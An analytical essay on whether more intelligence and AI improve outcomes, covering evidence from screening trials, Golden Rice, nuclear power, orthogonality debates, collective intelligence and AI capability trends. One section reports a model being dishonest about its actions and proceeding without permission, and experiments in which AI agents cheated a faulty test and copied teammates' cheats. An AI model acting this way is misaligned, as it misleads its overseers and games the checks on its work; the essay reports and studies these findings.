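Some of the best evidence on AI itself comes from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each scan. With AI, software first estimated the risk of cancer and marked suspicious areas, so that one radiologist could read most scans and two could read the riskiest.

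*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reported that screening detected 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without it, with no more false alarms. At those rates, AI-supported screening would find about 67 more cancers among 1,000 women who had the disease. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, though chance could explain this. An interim analysis had found that AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44 percent.

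Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a correlation, because the two groups of women should have differed only in how the hospitals screened them. The trial measured detection rather than survival, so it doesn't establish how many lives the software saved. The trial is good evidence that AI can add useful intelligence, but the software wasn't a frontier system, and most proposals to limit frontier systems wouldn't restrict it.

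### What it has cost to hold knowledge back

Optimists often point to technologies that could have saved lives but that people resisted, and Golden Rice is one of their favourite examples. A team led by the plant scientists Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced the first version in 2000. They had engineered the rice to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills young children in poor countries, many of whom eat little besides rice.

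Stein, Sachdev and Qaim (2006), in *Potential impact and cost-effectiveness of Golden Rice*, estimated how much the rice could improve health in India. They calculated that India lost about 2.3 million healthy years of life annually to deaths and illnesses caused by a lack of vitamin A. A child's death counts as all the years the child would have lived, and a year with damaged eyesight counts as a fraction of a year. They then estimated how much of this loss the rice would prevent, using surveys of rice consumption and assumptions about how much beta-carotene would survive storage and cooking and how many families would eat the rice. It would save about 0.2 million healthy years annually under pessimistic assumptions and about 1.4 million under optimistic ones.

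Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, used such figures to estimate the losses from the delay. They concluded that India had lost about 1.4 million life-years in the decade before they wrote. That is about 140,000 a year, which is below even the pessimistic estimate, so their assumptions about the benefits were not excessive. They also treated the Indian government as an investor who can approve a project now or wait for more information. They calculated that waiting made sense only if the government believed approval would cost at least 199 million dollars a year.

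Critics mainly dispute whether opposition caused the delay. Stone and Glover (2017), in *Disembedding grain*, studied Golden Rice in the Philippines and stressed the difficulty of breeding it into varieties that farmers would want to grow. They found little support for the claim that activists had delayed it. The first version also contained too little beta-carotene to do much good, so it could not have saved 140,000 life-years in 2002. A version with up to 23 times as much beta-carotene appeared only in 2005.

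In *Regulation must be revolutionized* (2010), Potrykus argued that the special requirements for genetically modified crops had delayed Golden Rice by many years. He and his critics could both be partly right, because breeders improve crops through field trials, which regulation slows. If technical problems explain half of the delay, India lost about 0.7 million life-years to regulation and opposition instead of 1.4 million, which is still an enormous loss. The restrictions have continued. The Philippines approved Golden Rice for cultivation in 2021, but a court there revoked the permit in 2024.

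The estimates for nuclear power are larger, and the method is simpler. Kharecha and Hansen (2013), in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, multiplied the electricity that nuclear plants had produced by the number of deaths that coal and gas cause per unit of electricity, mainly through air pollution. They subtracted the deaths due to nuclear power itself and concluded that it had prevented about 1.84 million deaths between 1971 and 2009. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates*, applied similar reasoning to plants that nobody built, and estimated that nuclear power could have prevented up to 9.5 million more deaths by 2015 if construction had kept growing as it did before the mid-1970s.

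Other researchers have studied actual shutdowns. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, Germany closed almost half of its nuclear capacity. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly power plant records to estimate which plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity. They estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year and that the phase-out cost society about 12 billion dollars a year in total. Their 2022 revision lowered the cost estimate to between 3 and 8 billion euros, still more than any plausible saving from fewer accidents and less waste.

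Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, found that electricity became more expensive after Japan closed its nuclear reactors following the Fukushima accident, so people used less heating in cold weather. They estimated at least 1,280 additional deaths by 2014 in the cities they studied, and concluded that more people had died from the higher prices than from the accident.

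All these numbers depend on what would have happened otherwise. In a comment on Kharecha and Hansen, Sovacool, Parenteau, Ramana and colleagues (2013) objected that, without reactors, the money could have gone to renewable energy and efficiency rather than coal and gas. This objection is weaker for the German reactors, since they already existed and hourly records show what replaced them. It is much stronger against Lang, who had to imagine four decades of construction. Rising building costs would have kept some of those plants from being built even without public opposition.

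The choice of examples also matters. People remember Golden Rice and nuclear power because resistance to them looks mistaken. A fair count would include restrictions that worked, such as the decision of Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, to withhold approval of the sedative thalidomide in the early 1960s. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in other countries. Nobody has added up all the restrictions on new technology, good and bad, but the German and Japanese cases are enough to show that caution can do harm. The people harmed are hard to identify, because it is hard to trace one patient's death from air pollution to the lack of a particular reactor.

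### Whether intelligence brings good aims

So far, intelligence and knowledge have mostly helped because most people wanted things like healthy children and cheap electricity. The value premise would be much stronger if intelligence itself made people, or machines, want good things.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, so greater intelligence doesn't guarantee better goals. He calls this the orthogonality thesis, because it treats intelligence and goals like the two axes of a graph, where a point can move along one without moving along the other. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The final goal of a system with a great deal of this skill could be to cure malaria, or only to produce as many paperclips as possible.

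One argument for the thesis goes back to the philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs don't move anyone to act without a desire. Two generals can agree on every fact about a city and disagree about whether to defend it or burn it down. If Hume is right, making a mind better at forming true beliefs need not change what it wants. Another argument starts from a machine that only answers questions. If it can work out the best way to make paperclips, an engineer could connect its answers to a factory, and the combined system would pursue paperclips as skilfully as the machine can plan.

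The thesis is only about what is possible. It implies that nobody can rely on intelligence alone to give a system good goals. It doesn't imply that intelligent systems will probably have bad goals, or that their goals are random. Developers try to train systems to have good ones.

Zador and LeCun (2019), who are optimistic about AI, wrote in *Don't Fear the Terminator* that "intelligence per se does not generate the drive for domination". They meant to reassure readers that a machine won't want power just because it is clever. The same reasoning implies that intelligence alone won't make a machine want to help people. Whether it does will depend on how people build and train it.

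The opposing view is that better reasoning tends to improve people's morals. Peter Singer, in *The Expanding Circle* (1981), compared reason to an escalator that can carry people further than they meant to go. Someone who claims a share of the food by saying "I am hungry" has given a reason that applies to every other hungry person. Over time, people who argue this way find it harder to justify caring only about their own family or nation. Steven Pinker, in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), used this idea to help explain the long decline of violence, which has coincided in part with better abstract reasoning. The correlation between intelligence and non-violence that Andreessen mentioned also fits this view.

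Müller and Cannon (2022) raised a related objection in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. A machine that surpasses humans in every kind of thinking would presumably also be better at thinking about which goals are worth having. They argued that people who warn of such a machine can't also assume that it only calculates the means to a goal it never questions.

This is a good objection to the idea that a brilliant machine would fail to notice that paperclips are pointless, but a machine could notice this and still not care. Singer's escalator works on people who already have some sympathy for others and want to justify themselves to them. A con artist may understand that the victim suffers and use that understanding to plan the fraud. The high scorers in the experiments of Proto and colleagues fit the orthogonality thesis better, since they were better at carrying out a plan but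 did not report stronger moral motives.

### Persson and Savulescu against Harris

Even if most people have good aims, a few don't. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu built an argument on this in *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement and the Urgent Imperative to Enhance the Moral Character of Humanity* (2008). They were discussing drugs, implants and genetic changes that would make people cleverer, but the argument covers anything that speeds up the growth of knowledge:

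1. Greater intelligence makes science advance faster.
2. Scientific advances put more destructive power within the reach of small groups and individuals.
3. A small number of people are willing to use it.
4. Harming is easier than benefiting, so the good done by everyone else may not make up for what those few do.
5. Therefore, faster growth of knowledge is dangerous unless people also become morally better.

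The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. Most adults with a car could kill several people this afternoon, but very few will ever have the chance to save several lives in an afternoon. Saving someone requires being there when their life is threatened and knowing what to do. An attacker only has to disrupt one of the thousands of things that a living body, a city or a power grid needs in order to work.

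Under this argument, spreading knowledge can increase the danger even if people don't become worse. Suppose one person in ten million would kill on a huge scale if they could. In a population of eight billion, that is 800 people. If only one in a hundred of them has the means, eight people are both willing and able to do it. If knowledge spreads until half of them have the means, that number rises to 400.

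Persson and Savulescu thought the remedy was moral enhancement, meaning biological or medical treatments that would strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. They admitted that it was probably a long way off. They did not say that cognitive enhancement would be bad overall. They wrote that they had given one reason against it, and they did not try to weigh it against the reasons in favour.

John Harris replied in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011), partly on grounds of liberty. He feared that treatments which made people unable to do wrong would take away the freedom to choose badly, and he thought that being good has little value without that freedom. If his objection to the remedy is right, the danger remains and there is one fewer way to reduce it.

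His other points bear on the value premise. He argued that much wrongdoing rests on false beliefs, such as those racists hold about other races, and that education and better reasoning can correct these beliefs. He also argued that humanity needs science to survive threats that nobody intends, such as new diseases, so slowing the growth of knowledge also harms people.

Persson and Savulescu answered that people often know what is right and don't do it. Many people know they could save a life by giving a modest sum to charity, and don't give. But Harris is right about prejudice. I would not expect neo-Nazis to be as common among people who have studied genetics as among people who haven't.

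That is only a guess, and even if it is correct, it covers only wrongdoing based on a mistake. Someone who releases a poison in a crowded station may have no false beliefs about what it will do. Harris's better point about such a person is that knowledge also helps the defenders. Whether it helps them enough depends on the kind of knowledge, so his reply can refute the claim that more knowledge is always dangerous, but it doesn't show that more knowledge is always good.

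### Two recent cases from AI

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra is an unusually clear example. According to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it did worse than its predecessor on two kinds of alignment test, which measure how well a model does what people want. It was not always honest about what it had done, and it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

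The improvement and the fault may be connected. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved on "laziness" (Milwaukee Sun, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). A lazy model gives up at obstacles, but a more persistent one may go around obstacles that someone put there on purpose, such as a request for a password. Jain described the problem as finding "the right line" between staying within scope and avoiding laziness (Sunil, 2026, *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns*).

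More capable models sometimes behave better. OpenAI had found that the earlier GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall to violate security and safety restrictions than the still older GPT-5.6 Sol. So behaviour improved with one new model and got worse in some respects with the next. This is what one would expect if ability and aims can vary independently, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that greater ability brings good aims.

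The other case is about groups of AI agents, which matter here because the optimist argument is about collective intelligence. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six commercial models. The agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the tests that checked their work was faulty and rejected correct code. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or break the instructions by writing code that tricked the test.

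Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. Vaid then let agents see a record of their teammates' work. When the record contained only honest work, 4 percent cheated, compared with 94 percent of agents that saw a cheat the system had accepted.

Rejecting cheats did not stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing one in the record, nearly always labeled as rejected. Vaid suggests two explanations. Agents may treat the "accepted" label as permission, and the code itself shows them a method that passes the test. The second explanation would account for the agents that copied rejected cheats.

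Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat. After three more rounds, cheating had risen from 11 to 30 percent, but it stayed at 12 percent where honest agents posted warnings. Warnings worked less well once the system had accepted a cheat. In a separate experiment with teams, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning when the system had accepted the cheat, compared with 20 percent when the cheat had no label.

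Sharing work lets a group know more than any of its members, but in these experiments it also spread cheating. The agents were just as capable alone as together, so ability can't explain the jump from 7 to 94 percent. The jump wasn't inevitable, since Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid thinks this may be partly due to its training. The evidence is limited, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks. On a second problem, none of the agents in the large networks cheated.

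### How far the value premise holds

These cases show that more intelligence doesn't always make things better. Even OpenAI, which had strong commercial reasons to release a more capable model, decided that this one was not good enough.

The claim that more intelligence makes things better "on the whole" has much stronger support. Iodine made large numbers of people cleverer and richer, AI helped Swedish radiologists find more cancers, and closing German reactors probably killed people. Anyone who wants less knowledge in general has to explain why the future should be so unlike this record. It takes a separate calculation to judge whether the total stays positive after including a small chance of catastrophe.

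But a good record for knowledge in general is only a starting point for judging a particular AI system. Most prescribed medicines do more good than harm, yet doctors still want to see trials of a new one. Similarly, history gives optimists a reason to hope that a new AI system will make things better, but they still need evidence about what it does, who will use it and whether it follows instructions.

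## Checking whether a limit on AI is a limit on collective intelligence

If more intelligence is good on the whole, restricting AI deprives people of that good only when AI adds to collective intelligence and the restriction keeps collective intelligence lower than it would otherwise be. The most direct check would be to measure collective intelligence with and without AI. Psychologists have a way to measure it in small groups, though they disagree about what the scores mean.

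### Measuring the intelligence of a group

People who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others, so psychologists can sum up much of the difference between people in a single intelligence score. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, looked for the same pattern in groups. They put 699 people into 192 groups of two to five and had each group work together on puzzles, brainstorming, moral decisions and negotiations.

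Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest. A single number, which the researchers called c, accounted for more than 40 percent of the differences in the groups' scores. It also helped predict how groups would do on a harder task, which was draughts against a computer in one study and an architectural design problem in the other. On the design problem, c predicted performance much better than the members' average IQ did. Groups with a high c took turns more evenly when they talked, included more women, and had members who were better at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes. If these findings are right, adding a brilliant person or machine may do little for a group that works together badly.

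Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta came to the opposite conclusion in *Smart groups of smart people* (2017). In three studies with 312 people, they found that members' IQ explained about 80 percent of the differences between groups, and that neither turn-taking nor the number of women made a group score higher. On their account, making a group more intelligent requires more intelligent members, which fits the optimists' argument better.

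*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) pooled 22 studies covering 1,356 groups. It again found a general factor, and the way a group worked together predicted that factor better than the members' skills did. Woolley co-wrote the paper, so this was not a fully independent check. LSE Business Review's *‘Collective intelligence’ is not necessarily present in virtual groups* (2017) reports that the factor may also be missing when groups work online. That is a reason to be careful about applying any of these results to AI, since people usually work with it by typing.

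Nobody has a score like c for humanity, because researchers calculate c from how scores vary across many groups doing the same tasks, and there is only one humanity. They could try to test humanity repeatedly over time, but its important problems don't repeat. For example, now that people have a smallpox vaccine, nobody can find out how quickly they would invent one today. Governments and publishers count patents and scientific papers every year, but scientists can publish more papers without solving more problems.

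Therefore, neither optimists nor supporters of limits can show whether AI has raised humanity's collective intelligence by some percentage, so both have to argue from smaller cases.

### People working with AI

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the best-known summary of early research, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people without it, but on average they did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better, perhaps because people overruled correct answers that they couldn't recognise as correct.

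The second result barely weakens the contribution premise, though critics of AI sometimes cite it as a failure. A group that has an AI system can let it work alone on the tasks it does better alone. AI adds to collective intelligence as long as people with it are more capable than people without it, and the experiments support that. They also suggest that people were wasting part of the gain.

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble worked on product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. One person with AI did about as well as a pair without it. Pairs with AI were the most likely to produce ideas ranked in the top tenth, so a human colleague still added something.

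*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a newer experiment by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR randomly gave participants either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older model Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to speed up a program that gives an AI model extra training. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

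Everyone in this experiment used AI, so it can't measure how much AI adds in total. But it does measure how much more a newer model adds than an older one, which is what people would lose if a limit kept the newer model from them. Optimists have few measurements this relevant to their argument. But the experiment was a pilot with a single task, and that task was AI research, where the models are unusually strong.

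Elsewhere, AI still falls short of people. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, where Hong works. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, though the six included the two best models on Epoch's index of AI capability.

In some research, AI now supplies the main ideas and people check and explain them. In November three computer scientists published a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", according to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify. The published work was still a joint product, because other researchers can use a clear explanation more easily than a raw one.

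### More papers on fewer topics

Making each scientist more productive with AI doesn't necessarily make science as a whole more capable. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers had used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and began leading projects 1.37 years earlier. But the study also found that AI narrowed the focus of science as a whole.

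The researchers then measured the range of subjects the papers covered. They represented each paper as a point in a mathematical space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and compared how much of the space each group of papers covered. Research that used AI covered 4.63 percent less of it than research that didn't. It also led to 22 percent less engagement between scientists, measured by how often later papers on the same work cited one another.

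Hao and colleagues think that AI draws scientists towards subjects that already have plenty of data, because the tools work best there. A scientist who moves to such a subject may gain while science loses a little, because the scientist has left a neglected question for a popular one.

This weakens any argument that simply adds up individual gains, but it doesn't show that AI has made science less capable overall. The narrowing was small, and a field can lose a few topics and still learn much more about the rest. It's also uncertain how much of the threefold difference in output AI caused, because ambitious scientists with good funding may have taken up AI sooner and would have published more anyway. Most of the AI in these papers was specialised software from before 2026. A general model that needs little data from a particular field might draw people back to neglected subjects, but nobody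 has yet shown that it does.

### A proof that nobody had before

Mathematics offers a more clear-cut case. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which settled a question that had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two calculations on a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, they are:

- the determinant, ad − bc
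- the permanent, ad + bc

For a larger table, both calculations multiply together one number from each row and column, and repeat this for every possible choice. The permanent adds all the products, while the determinant gives half of them a minus sign first. A table with 20 rows has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products, but the minus signs make a shortcut possible, so a computer can find its determinant in a few thousand steps. In the 1970s the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut.

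More exactly, the conjecture was that no method using only addition and multiplication can compute the permanent in a number of steps that stays below some fixed power of n, such as n³ or n¹⁰⁰. Lance Fortnow, a specialist in the field, explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that Anthropic's paper proves the number of steps grows at least as fast as 2 raised to a constant times (log n)^(4/3). This eventually exceeds any fixed power nᵏ, which equals 2 raised to k log n, because (log n)^(4/3) grows faster than log n. OpenAI's proof gives 5/4 in place of 4/3, as Aaronson notes, which is slightly weaker but also enough. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps, so the permanent may be much harder than either proof shows.

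Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks mathematical reasoning line by line. Tom Gur, a computer scientist at Cambridge, said the result went far beyond earlier techniques, according to 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*. With AI, people solved a problem that they had failed to solve for more than forty years. The contribution premise is true in this case, which is enough to refute the claim that AI can only repeat what people already know.

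### Solving a problem and understanding it

Many leading mathematicians are unhappy about such successes. In September, a week after AI solved another of the field's biggest problems, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a joint declaration (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*). The declaration, which Tao (2026) published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the main goal of understanding.

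The medallists explain that solving a famous problem used to work as a proxy because it almost certainly required new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas until a student could learn them from a textbook. When an AI company rushes to announce a solution, the solution may be correct even though no person has had the idea behind it. The medallists fear that producing true statements faster and faster could "destroy fertile ground". They also say that AI could speed up real understanding, and that the outcome depends largely on the people who control the technology.

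A good example of what worried them came soon afterwards, in October, when OpenAI released results on 372 mathematical problems at once. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote the next day that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human. One of them settled a problem that Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist married to Aaronson, had worked on for many years. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help. But when she asked an AI model to state one step clearly, it pieced the statement together from claims scattered throughout the paper.

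Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks the objection "will not age well". He replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that mathematicians have changed their idea of understanding before. They already accept the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. It may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret an AI system's output, and Nguyen doesn't think that is necessarily bad.

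Nguyen is right that a community can understand something that none of its members fully understands, but some member has to understand each part. Hardly anyone yet understood the parts of the October proofs. The medallists' objection does not refute the contribution premise as a claim about solving problems, but it matters more to someone who values understanding for its own sake.

Because people have limited time to study proofs, a slowdown could also reduce their understanding of mathematics by less than it reduces AI's output. Suppose mathematicians can properly absorb 50 major results a year. If AI produces 400 a year and a slowdown cuts this to 200, they will still absorb 50. They might learn somewhat less, since they would have fewer results to choose from and weaker AI to explain them, but they would not lose half of their new understanding. The loss would be larger in a field like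 medicine, where patients can benefit from a drug that nobody fully understands.

### A slower rate is not a cap

Even if AI adds a great deal, pacing it is different from stopping it. The difference is easy to calculate with METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure.

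METR's researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, AI engineering and computer security, and then have the model attempt the same tasks several times. Models usually succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so the researchers fit a falling curve to the results and find the human completion time at which it crosses 50 percent. If that time is two hours, the model has a two-hour horizon.

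A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, and AI is usually several times faster on the tasks it completes. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of around that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

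*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues, the horizon after t months will be 27 × 2^(t/3.6) hours. It will reach 167 hours, about what a person works in a month, after about 9.5 months, because 167 is 6.2 times 27 and log₂(6.2) is about 2.6 doublings.

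Now suppose pacing makes each doubling take twice as long. The table shows how long AI would take to reach a working month and a working year.

| Target | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7.2 months | Halt at 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 9.5 months | 19 months | Never, while the halt lasts |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 22 months | 45 months | Never, while the halt lasts |

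At half the speed, AI would reach a working month in about June 2028 instead of September 2027. Only the halt would prevent AI from reaching it. Someone who says that pacing "caps" intelligence is confusing the slowdown in the table's middle column with the halt in the last column.

The optimists still have a point about the size of the loss. When the faster path reached 167 hours, the slower path would have reached only 67. The delay would also grow, from 9.5 months for the first target to 22 for the second. A permanent speed limit would therefore keep AI falling further behind where it could have been, though no level would stay out of reach forever.

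### How far to trust these dates

The calculation is an illustration and shouldn't be read as a forecast, partly because its starting point of 27 hours is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by a blogger writing as ErnestScribbler, reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the estimates of how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Applied to the 27 hours, that would put a horizon of one working month about 5 to 14 months away at the current pace.

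Equal steps in task length may also not be equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The relation between length and difficulty was close to regular for longer tasks, but nobody knows whether it will stay regular for tasks that take a month.

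METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons projected from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google released about their own work. At a success rate of 80 percent, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as the real ones at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. Closing a 33-fold gap would take about five doublings, or 18 months at the rate METR found, but Naam argues that progress on real work is slower.

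METR also found weaknesses in AI models on tasks that need judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress, or thought they had. In January, Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, guessed that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this was much too low, because a new model had already reached about 12 hours, though with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR reported 27 hours in November, which is close to her first guess, but it had added harder tasks by then, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable.

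Even with these uncertainties, slowing AI progress doesn't in itself limit how far it can go. If growth continues at a steady doubling time, making each doubling take twice as long doubles the wait for any target, whatever the starting point. If progress stalls for some other reason, AI may never reach the target at either speed, but the slower pace wouldn't be the cause.

### What keeps growing under a limit

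The time horizon describes the best models, but collective intelligence also depends on how many people use AI and how well they use it. A limit on frontier systems leaves existing ones in place. Hospitals without AI for breast screening could still adopt the kind that worked in Sweden, and companies could still learn which tasks to hand over to AI.

Learning to use a technology can take decades. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces how American factories took up electric motors, which supplied less than 5 percent of their mechanical power in 1899 and more than half by 1919. At first, many owners replaced a steam engine with one large motor that drove every machine through the same shafts and belts. Later they gave each machine its own motor, which let them rearrange the factory around the work. The motors also improved during those years, but much of the gain came from using them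 differently.

Wider use of an AI system could raise the average benefit more than improving the system would. Suppose one clinic in ten uses an AI system and gains one unit of benefit from it. If the system became twice as good but no more clinics adopted it, the average benefit per clinic would rise from 0.1 to 0.2. If the system stayed the same but six clinics in ten used it, the average would rise to 0.6. Without a limit on AI, the clinics could have both the better system and the wider use.

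So collective intelligence can grow even during a halt, because people can still spread the AI they have, train more scientists and improve their institutions. The gains from spreading AI run out once nearly everyone who could benefit from it uses it well, and a halt that lasted beyond that point would hold collective intelligence back more.

Optimists can reply that the hardest problems may need the very systems that a limit rules out. Running many copies of a weaker model can make up for a low chance of success per attempt, but not for a negligible one. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of a thousand independent attempts succeeds is 63 percent. If each has a one in ten million chance, it is about 0.01 percent. In that case, a stronger model could matter more than adding many new users.

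VP ≠ VNP supports this reply. 张 reports that Anthropic's proof came from an internal research version of Claude, not a model available by subscription. A halt early in 2026 might well have left the question open for years. But the public can benefit from a system it can't use, because anyone can read the proof. A rule that only delayed the release of such systems would have set mathematicians back less than a rule against building them.

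The reply is also weaker for problems that stronger systems may not solve soon either. The most famous is P versus NP, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow tells readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. If he is right, delaying frontier systems by a year would do little to set back work on that problem, but the same delay could lead to many deaths if it held up a drug that a new model was about to find.

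## Telling general scientific knowledge apart from frontier systems

Many optimists doubt that a limit on frontier systems can leave the rest of science unaffected. Readers can check a particular proposal by asking which ingredient of AI it restricts and who would lose what.

| What the rule restricts | Example | Who loses, and what |
|---|---|---|
| Published ideas | Classifying papers on new network designs | Every scientist who would have learned from the papers |
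| Training methods | Allowing only approved methods for new models | Researchers who want to try something new |
| Weights | Forbidding a developer to publish a model's weights | People who would have run or altered their own copy |
| Computing power | Prohibiting training above a compute threshold | Developers who can afford such training, and their future users |
| Running copies | Cutting agents off from the internet | People who wanted the agents to do online work |
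| Access | Offering a model only to approved users | Everyone else who would have used it |

Rules near the top of the table come closest to restricting science itself, because people in any field can build on a published idea. Someone who loses access to one model can still read the research behind it and use other models. But the table doesn't rank rules by how much harm they do. An access rule that shut out a whole continent could do more harm than classifying one minor paper.

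### LeCun and the printing press

In two speeches in June 2026, LeCun argued that limiting access to AI restricts knowledge. He told an audience at the United Nations that limiting access for security reasons was like limiting the use of the printing press in the 15th century, and called it "akin to medieval obscurantism", meaning a deliberate effort to keep people ignorant (transcript in Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI*, 2026). At VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, he added that the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire had tried to resist the press, which went on to bring mass literacy and the Enlightenment (French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*).

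The comparison rests on an argument about who controls information. People increasingly ask an AI assistant instead of looking something up, and LeCun thinks every assistant is biased, as every newspaper is. If a handful of American and Chinese companies supply all the assistants, they will filter what everyone else learns. He therefore wants many different assistants. Most countries can't afford to build a good one from scratch, so they need open models they can adapt. He thinks people have greatly overstated the danger that criminals will use these models for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

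This is a good reason to be wary of rules against open models. It is a weaker objection to the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because both were closed models from one of the few companies that LeCun worries about, and the suspension didn't restrict open models. He could reply that the suspension proved his point, since users abroad discovered that the US government could switch off AI they relied on. That is a strong argument for having alternatives to American models, but it doesn't show that the suspension kept knowledge from anyone who had those alternatives.

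### What happened to printing

LeCun is right that printing mattered. Jeremiah Dittmar's *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011) found that European cities with a press by 1500 grew much faster afterwards than similar cities without one, although they had not been growing faster before.

In *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, the historian Kathryn Schwartz (2017) found only weak evidence for the widely repeated claim that Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in the Ottoman Empire in 1485 and Selim I renewed the ban in 1515, since much of the story comes from European writers. Jewish printers were working in Istanbul by the early 1500s, but Muslims in the empire had no Turkish-language press until the 1720s, when Ibrahim Müteferrika got the sultan's permission to print books on non-religious subjects. Rulers may have caused part of the delay, but a lack of customers and the large trade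 in handwritten books may also have contributed.

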